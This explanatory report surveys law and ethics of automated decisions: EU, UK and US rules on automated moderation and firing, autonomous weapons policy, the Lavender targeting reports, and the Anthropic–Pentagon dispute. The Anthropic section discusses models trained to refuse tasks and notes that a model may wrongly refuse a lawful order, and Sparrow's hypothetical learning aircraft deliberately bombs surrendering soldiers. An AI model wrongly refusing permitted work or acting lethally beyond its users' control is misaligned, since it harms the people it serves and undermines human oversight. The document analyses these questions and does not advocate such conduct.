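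The member states' governments, represented in the Council of the EU, seem to have abandoned the idea. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council had dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists many changes in that position but none to Article 22.

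The proposal could still return in negotiations. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks will begin once the European Parliament agrees on its position. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing Article 22 applies.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds, rather than only under the three old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

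The British Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so having an employee click "approve" without thinking should not be enough to avoid the rules. But those rules are now less strict. A British company may generally make the decision automatically and offer a human review afterwards, which helps only people who know about the decision and ask for a review.

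### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design and use a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR mainly concerns individual decisions. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

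Article 14 also requires the supplier to help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias. This is a modest safeguard, since reminders to check the computer did little to help the students in Skitka's experiments. Article 26 is more practical because it requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

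None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU adopted amendments on 29 June 2026 that postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were late. The delay gives them more time to comply but leaves people without these protections for at least another sixteen months.

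The list of high-risk uses includes systems that judge whether people qualify for public benefits, assess their creditworthiness, or help decide whom to hire and fire. It does not include ordinary content moderation. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out. The list does cover AI intended to influence how people vote, but a hate speech filter would not qualify merely because it removed political posts.

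Some faulty benefit systems could also fall outside the AI Act. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would probably exclude Robodebt's income averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, so a solely automated debt notice could violate it even if the program only divided annual income by 26.

### American platforms and the First Amendment

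Americans have few federal rights against a platform whose AI system removes their posts. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, not from private companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) also protects platforms from most lawsuits over moderation. They are generally not liable as publishers for what users post, or for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. This protection applies whether a person or a program removed the post.

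Section 230 has a strong justification. Platforms would probably remove anything that looked risky if they were liable for every defamatory post, and they might leave abuse online if they were liable for every mistaken removal. But a user who loses an account because of a crude classifier usually has no better legal claim than one who loses it after an employee carefully considers the case.

Texas and Florida tried to limit this freedom in 2021. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida's restricted the removal of political candidates and news organisations. Both laws also required platforms to explain their decisions to users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

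A majority of the justices nevertheless gave the lower courts some guidance. They reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it assembles a feed according to its own content rules, much as a newspaper does when it chooses which articles to print. A state therefore may not interfere simply because it wants a different balance of views.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but doubted that this reasoning covers every algorithm. If people decide to exclude a certain message and software finds the posts that contain it, the software carries out their editorial choice. She asked what would happen if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful content. If an LLM, rather than the owners, determines what is hateful, it is less clear that a human has made an expressive choice.

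The answer may depend on how detailed the platform's instructions to the model are. A platform that gives its model a 30-page policy and tests the results has made far more editorial choices than one that writes "remove hate speech" and accepts whatever the model does. Staff at the second platform may not even know what view the removals express.

Even in the second case, a good reply is that the company is still expressing itself, because it chose the model, can replace it and presents the feed as its own service. Similarly, a newspaper that lets a freelance editor choose its readers' letters is still expressing itself, even if the owner never reads them. The reply is weaker if the First Amendment mainly protects human choices, because the editor is a person with her own views and constitutional rights, while an LLM has no such rights.

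If courts decided that some AI moderation is not expression, states could more easily require explanations or human appeals, but they could also more easily force platforms to carry views the state favours. Barrett raised the question without answering it, and her separate opinion does not bind lower courts.

### California's law on automated firing

States have more freedom to regulate decisions that are not editorial. On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called it the first such law in the country. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

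If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person has to corroborate the result. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads employees' timecards and flags one employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer sees from her file that she is on protected leave, the employer can't use the report to punish her.

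The employer must then tell a disciplined or dismissed employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

The law has two weaknesses. It does not define "primarily", so an employer might claim that a score was only one factor among several and skip both the review and the notice. It also lets the reviewer use either the data behind the result or other evidence. In the timecard example, a reviewer who checked only the timecards would confirm that the employee had been absent and miss the mistake, which can be found only by opening her file.

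The law is also narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the legislature removed protections for gig workers, such as drivers who find jobs through an app. These workers are among the people most exposed to automated dismissal. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work protects them more directly. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and member states had to adopt it into national law by 2 December 2026.

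California's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law. They will depend on employers' records to find out whether a reviewer really examined a case, because a dismissed employee sees only a notice saying that someone did.

### Deadlines that favour software

Other laws make human review harder by setting short deadlines for removing posts. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, a platform has one hour to remove a post after receiving an order from a national authority. An official has already judged the post, so the platform mainly needs a way to receive and carry out orders at any time of day.

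The regulation does not require platforms to use automated tools. It also excludes material shared for journalism, education, research or art, or to counter terrorism, which should protect the man with the cousin. But authorities can require a platform that has received repeated orders to take further measures against terrorist content, and software is an obvious choice. If the platform uses software, the regulation calls for human oversight to avoid removing lawful posts.

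The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from that person, and it must also try to find identical copies. Since May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission has been able to act against platforms that fail to comply.

Here the platform itself has to judge the request, and the law gives it an incentive to remove the image. It risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but it is not liable if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to an appeal. There is still a strong reason to act quickly, because people can keep copying the image while it stays up, and removing it later does not delete those copies.

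India has much shorter deadlines. Since February 2026, its rules have generally given platforms three hours to comply with a removal order from a court or the government, down from 36. Platforms have two hours to act on complaints about intimate images, down from 24.

The effect of a deadline depends on how unevenly complaints arrive. Suppose ten reviewers can together handle 100 complaints an hour, and 50 normally come in. After a riot, 1,000 extra complaints arrive at once. The reviewers can clear them in 20 hours, within a 48-hour limit. To clear them in two hours, the platform would need 55 reviewers on duty, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Letting software decide, or removing everything that people report, is much cheaper.

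### Filters and lawful speech

The CJEU has set some limits on how far the law can push platforms towards automatic removal. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, large sharing services must make best efforts to block works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the court to strike down that duty, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering every upload, which would block lawful quotations and parodies.

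In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the biggest services would have to use automatic filters and that checking posts before publication restricts freedom of expression. It still upheld the rule because the copyright directive contains safeguards. Copyright owners must first supply the relevant information, and platforms have no general duty to monitor content. Users must have access to a complaint procedure in which people review the decisions, to out-of-court settlement, and to the courts.

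The court also held that allowing an appeal after a post is blocked is not enough. Platforms must not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, since it could block lawful speech. The law also cannot require platforms to block posts if they would have to make their own independent assessment to identify them as unlawful. An upload that matches a whole film is therefore a good candidate for automatic blocking, but a 20-second clip in a critical review is not.

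The court didn't specify how many mistakes would make a filter inadequate, so governments and platforms have a principle to follow but no error rate to test filters against. No useful filter would meet a standard of zero mistakes, but under a standard of 99 per cent accuracy on lawful posts, large services could still block an enormous number of them.

The judgment also concerns filters that a law effectively requires, so it does not directly limit platforms that filter posts under their own rules. Such rules are the basis for nearly all the restrictions that Meta, Pinterest and TikTok report in the EU. For those decisions, users depend mainly on their DSA rights to be given reasons and to complain, and on the DSA's general requirement that platforms consider fundamental rights when they enforce their terms.

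### Who has which protection

| Law | Who it protects | Decisions covered | Remedy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Users in the EU | Restrictions on posts and accounts | Reasons, a complaint not decided solely by software, non-binding outside settlement, court | In force; preliminary finding against Meta over complaints |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People whose personal data the GDPR covers | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A ban with three exceptions; human intervention and a chance to contest | In force; courts have applied it to credit scores, Uber and X |
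| Data (Use and Access) Act | People whose data UK law covers | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People affected by high-risk systems | Listed uses such as benefits, credit and employment; not ordinary moderation | Human oversight built into the system | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
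| Section 230 | Platforms | Most moderation decisions | Protection from lawsuits; little help for users | In force |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Employees, but not gig workers | Discipline and firing | Human corroboration, written notice, a description of the data | Starts in July 2027 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People shown in intimate images | A platform's failure to remove an image | Removal within 48 hours; no appeal for the person who posted it | Enforceable since May 2026 |
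| EU copyright directive, Article 17 | Copyright owners and people who upload lawful material | Blocking of uploads | Complaint with human review, outside settlement, court | In force; the CJEU upheld it in 2022 |

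## Who decides when a weapon can choose its own target?

People decide what kind of target an autonomous weapon may attack, where it may look and for how long. The weapon then picks the particular target itself. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, although the general law of armed conflict covers them. The US Defense Department has its own policy, which President Donald Trump ordered it to revise in June 2026.

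### From activation to attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy tanks behind enemy lines and has drones that can find them without a pilot. Engineers have trained the drones' software to recognise tanks and set the score at which it treats something as a match. A commander chooses the area to search, the time limit and the number of drones, and an operator activates the drones.

Each drone flies to the area and scans the ground. Its software compares sensor readings with a target profile, the set of characteristics that marks something as a target. A tank's profile might combine its shape with the heat of its engine, while a radar station's could be little more than a radio frequency. When a vehicle matches the profile, the drone dives at it without human approval. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI at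 all. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

The commander's choice of search area can matter as much as the software. Suppose the drones recognise 90 per cent of tanks and mistake 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 10 tanks and 20 civilian lorries, they would identify 9 tanks correctly and mistake 1 lorry for a tank. In a town with 10 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles, they would identify the same number of tanks but mistake 20 civilian vehicles for tanks, so more than two thirds of their identifications would be wrong. The commander's information also goes out of date, because if a drone can search for six hours, a convoy of refugees may enter the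 desert long after she assessed it.

### Missile defence, loitering munitions and target lists

Armed forces have used automatic missile defences for decades. A ship's Phalanx gun can detect an incoming missile by radar, work out whether it threatens the ship, and fire. The crew chooses when to switch on the automatic mode and can stop the gun, so they are on the loop. The target profile is unusually safe because few civilian objects over open sea are small, fast and heading straight for a warship.

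A target profile can fail over land when friendly aircraft are nearby. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the returning jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification and fired, so human oversight did not prevent the error.

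A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. The term applies whether or not a person chooses the target. Israel's Harpy homes in on radar signals without further approval, while other models send video to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the attack. Activists cited in an Associated Press report carried by WFTV say drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but not yet widely. Outsiders often can't check such claims, because a video of a strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

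Other military systems only recommend targets to people. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of government experts on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), does not include them in its working description, which covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring the rules closer to where people and machines make those decisions. But the broader definition would be hard to apply, because ordinary intelligence databases also help select targets, and a treaty would need a way to distinguish them from the software it covers.

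### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into a recommendation system called Lavender. The investigation was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, though the total depended on where the army set the threshold.

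According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved using Lavender's lists to choose targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

That check could catch very few of the mistakes the officers described. It would pass the men in the police or civil defence whom Lavender sometimes marked because their communications resembled those of militants. It would also pass men whom Lavender marked because they shared a militant's name or had been given a phone that once belonged to one.

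If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 mistakes. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The army did not attack everyone on the list, but each mistaken attack could kill many people besides the man Lavender had marked. The officers said the army often bombed targets at home, and that in the first weeks it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. People set that limit, and a more accurate system would not have changed it.

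The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definition.

This disagreement is partly about words, because a database that combines sources and ranks people could do everything the officers described. Both accounts may also be accurate if the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing what happened under pressure. The officers' account fits the research on automation bias, but they spoke anonymously, and the approval records that could test their claims are secret.

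### What a commander has to judge

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Because these duties belong to people, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to satisfy them in advance for every attack the weapon might make.

For the drones that target tanks, distinction means the commander needs good reason to believe that whatever matches the target profile in that area will be a military target. Proportionality is harder because it compares expected civilian deaths with the expected military advantage, and both can change by the hour. Attacking a tank beside a school might be lawful at midnight but unlawful at noon. If the drone can't recognise a school, the commander has to avoid schools by limiting where and when it operates. Precautions include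 calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, which requires a way to notice the mistake and stop the drone.

Target profiles are less reliable for people than for tanks. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains legal protection at once, though his uniform and body heat stay the same. In many wars, fighters wear no uniform, and a farmer may carry a rifle.

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. The second group could include a weapon that keeps learning after its last test. For other autonomous weapons, it wants to restrict the types of target and how long, how widely and how often the weapons may be used. It also wants them kept away from civilians and supervised by people who can intervene. These limits would confine a weapon to conditions where a commander's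 advance judgement is likely to hold.

A ban on targeting people would still let autonomous weapons kill them. A drone that attacks lorries could kill a driver and twenty passengers without breaking the ban, because its target profile describes a lorry. The ban would also rule out an automatic gun that protects a remote outpost from attackers on foot, even if no civilian lived within miles. Supporters can answer that engineers can at least implement a rule about target profiles and inspectors can test it, unlike a rule that requires a machine to recognise surrender.

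### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 version. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. The US government says the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise that judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On this reading, the commander who chose an empty desert and a short time limit may have exercised enough judgement before launch. The standard can therefore suit both a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but "appropriate" does not set a minimum level of judgement that an officer must meet.

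The directive's firmer requirements are procedural. Senior officials must generally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. Supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack are exempt, as long as they don't select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, and Congress has since required that it be notified of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). According to Breaking Defense (2023), the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

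On 5 June 2026, Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year after that. These instructions are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption of military AI and for systems that are reliable, controllable and lawful. The deadline passed in early September. By the start of December, the department did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

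US military doctrine had already begun to change. In April, the military revised a targeting manual without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The manual calls current practice "human in the loop" and foresees systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It also warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This response is consistent with the manual if the official was describing only current practice.

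The Pentagon also plans to give the forces that would use such weapons their own headquarters. A memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets a goal of having a new command for unmanned weapons ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if the legislation doesn't arrive.

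Oversight is growing more slowly. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, but the directive's flexible standard depends on qualified people to apply it.

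### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and treaty supporters want another for autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

Support for a protocol grew during 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that over 40 states backed negotiations on the experts' draft at the start of a meeting in March, and over 70 by the end of the week. The experts agreed on their final report in September. Ahead of the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. In the joint appeal *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*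 (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker decision. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". According to the Associated Press, the agreed verb was "elaborate".

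The choice of "elaborate" rather than "negotiate" matters because "negotiate" implies a treaty, whereas governments can elaborate a declaration that binds nobody. Still, the mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They now have to produce the instrument itself, though its legal status is still open.

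The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Campaigners blamed Russia in particular for obstructing the talks. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, says Russia dragged out the proceedings. The article also lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although drones are central to its defence against Russia.

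Serious arguments support the American position. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. A ban would restrain the states that obey it, but a rival could violate it undetected, because a software change that no inspector sees could let a drone attack without an operator's approval. Trump's memorandum also claims that AI can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. If that is right, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

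Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law leaves too much to each government's interpretation. With a specific rule, engineers would know what to avoid before they build a weapon, and a government would have grounds to complain before its civilians died. Hidden software makes cheating easier, but a state could still inspect captured weapons, and most governments buy arms from companies that would have to follow the rule openly.

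In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so broad support is enough there but not in Geneva. The supporters could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and in 2025 five countries bordering Russia moved to leave the landmine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could shape the industry and discourage some buyers, but it might not bind the armed forces with the most advanced systems.

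Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The disagreement is mainly about how much harm the delay will do. Two years is quick for arms control, but by 2028 armies may have bought weapons and built units they will be reluctant to give up.

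### Nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The US–Chinese statement is a political promise with no means of verification, and it doesn't define "control".

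Trump's June 2026 memorandum appears to have removed an explicit American prohibition on some uses of AI in nuclear decisions. It rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI together with "associated guidance". That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The new memorandum does not propose automating a launch, and a separate policy statement by Congress, in the defence act for 2025, still supports requiring human action to carry out such a decision.

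A president could also make the final decision but have little control over it, if software supplied the warning and ranked the responses, and there were only a few minutes to choose. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Petrov could doubt the warning because he had some idea of what a real attack would look like on the system. An officer who receives only a confident summary from an AI model would have less basis for doubting it.

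### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, tried to limit the Pentagon's use of them by contract. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and that September asked for access for "all lawful uses". According to the company's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

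Anthropic's terms were stricter than a "lawful" use standard, because no US law bans fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite or waive. A contract term would have bound the Pentagon even after a policy change, which gave Anthropic a reason to want it and the Pentagon a reason to refuse.

Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, an objection that better models could in principle overcome. The Pentagon maintains that private companies should not constrain military action. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and an officer can't pause an operation to ask how a supplier interprets its terms. In court, the government said that Anthropic's refusal created uncertainty about how it could use Claude and risked disabling military systems during operations.

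These arguments justify switching suppliers more easily than punishing one. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. California judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation that month. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The military was still using Claude at the time to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

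Lin struck down that designation in August. The law behind it requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) quotes her calling the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless". The government said it acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, not because of the company's views.

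On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied these words to the way Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why".

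The court's reasoning could apply well beyond one company, because almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The court treated these refusals as a reason to fear that a system would fail its users. They are also one of the few checks left when software replaces soldiers who might disobey an unlawful order. Both can be true, because a model that refuses an unlawful order may also wrongly refuse a lawful one while people are under fire.

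Trump's memorandum applies the Pentagon's view to other suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to temporary exceptions. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, saying the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

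## Is deciding who may speak like deciding whom to kill?

Deciding who may speak is like deciding whom to kill when a machine makes the decision without human judgement, or when nobody can be held accountable for the result. Some objections to autonomous weapons are based on those features, so they also apply to automated bans and removals. Objections based on the target's death are much weaker when the penalty is the removal of a post.

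### Who answers for the mistake

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines upset the usual way of deciding who is to blame. Normally, an operator who follows the manual is responsible for what the machine does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. Both rules depend on control, since it is unfair to blame people for things they could neither predict nor prevent. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so it can do harm even if the manufacturer built it properly and the operator followed the instructions.

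Matthias's argument applies easily to speech because it requires only a machine that nobody fully controls. Nobody dies in his examples. A lift that learns traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. A program wrongly tells a patient that she has lung cancer. A robot pet that has taught itself to gallop to save its battery runs into a child. Matthias also lists software that filters web documents among the learning machines already in use.

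*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) takes up the same problem in war. It imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and if the aircraft has learned from experience, they may be no more responsible for its choices than parents are for a grown child's. The commander accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing artillery, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish him for its choice. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

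Sparrow then adds the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed the person and why. He concludes that armies should not use weapons if no one can be responsible for the deaths they cause. That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to speech. Few people would say that a company may filter spam only if someone can be held responsible for every joke the filter removes by mistake.

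The gap is also smaller on a platform. A company can test a model before using it, watch the results and switch it off. It can estimate how many lawful posts the model will remove, though not which ones. Matthias thought such statistics did not settle responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run well doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. He is right about blame for a single error. But a company that expects to wrong thousands of people and goes ahead has made a choice, and it can answer for it by restoring accounts, giving reasons and paying for losses.

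Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a similar arrangement for armies, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the officer has agreed to take the blame. But his agreement doesn't give him control over the weapon or explain to a family why the machine chose their son. The idea suits companies better, since they profit from the system and money can repair much of the harm.

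When nobody answers for a wrongful ban, it is usually because of a decision by the company or by lawmakers. American law, for example, shields platforms from most claims over moderation. It is also easier to avoid responsibility when one firm supplies the model, another supplies the reviewers, and a third sets the policy. Heyns (2017) observes of autonomous weapons that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is.

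### Does a person have to decide?

The lawyer Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, raised a different objection in a 2013 report. He asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law and save lives on average. In his view, a human being has to make the decision and take moral responsibility for each life lost. If that is right, no improvement in accuracy could make such weapons acceptable. Heyns cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, and that any death without one is arbitrary.

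Critics reply that ordinary weapons are no more respectful. *Robots and Respect*, a 2016 response to a later article by Sparrow, calls the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference never considers the individual people there. A supporter of Heyns could answer that somebody at least chose that place and time, but a commander who sends drones into a search area has also chosen a place and a time. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it grows with the size of the area and the length of the search. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) names philosophers on both sides.

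Heyns's principle covers more than killing, since his 2013 report says that most legal and moral codes assume a human will decide when the result could be loss of life or "other grave consequences". Permanently banning someone as a supposed child abuser is grave, as is cancelling a student's visa over a misread post, but removing an advertisement for fake watches is not. Part of the injury to the banned user or the student is that nobody considered whether the accusation was true. The dignity objection therefore applies to only a small share of decisions about speech.

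The dignity objection is also easier to meet for speech than for killing. A platform can suspend an account first and have a person review the case afterwards. If the reviewer really listens, the user gets most of the human consideration that the automated decision lacked. Someone killed by mistake can't benefit from a later hearing. Dignity can even count in favour of acting automatically. If a public post shows a journalist with a bullseye over her face, leaving it up until a reviewer is free does not show her much respect.

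### Could machines obey the rules better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 US military survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

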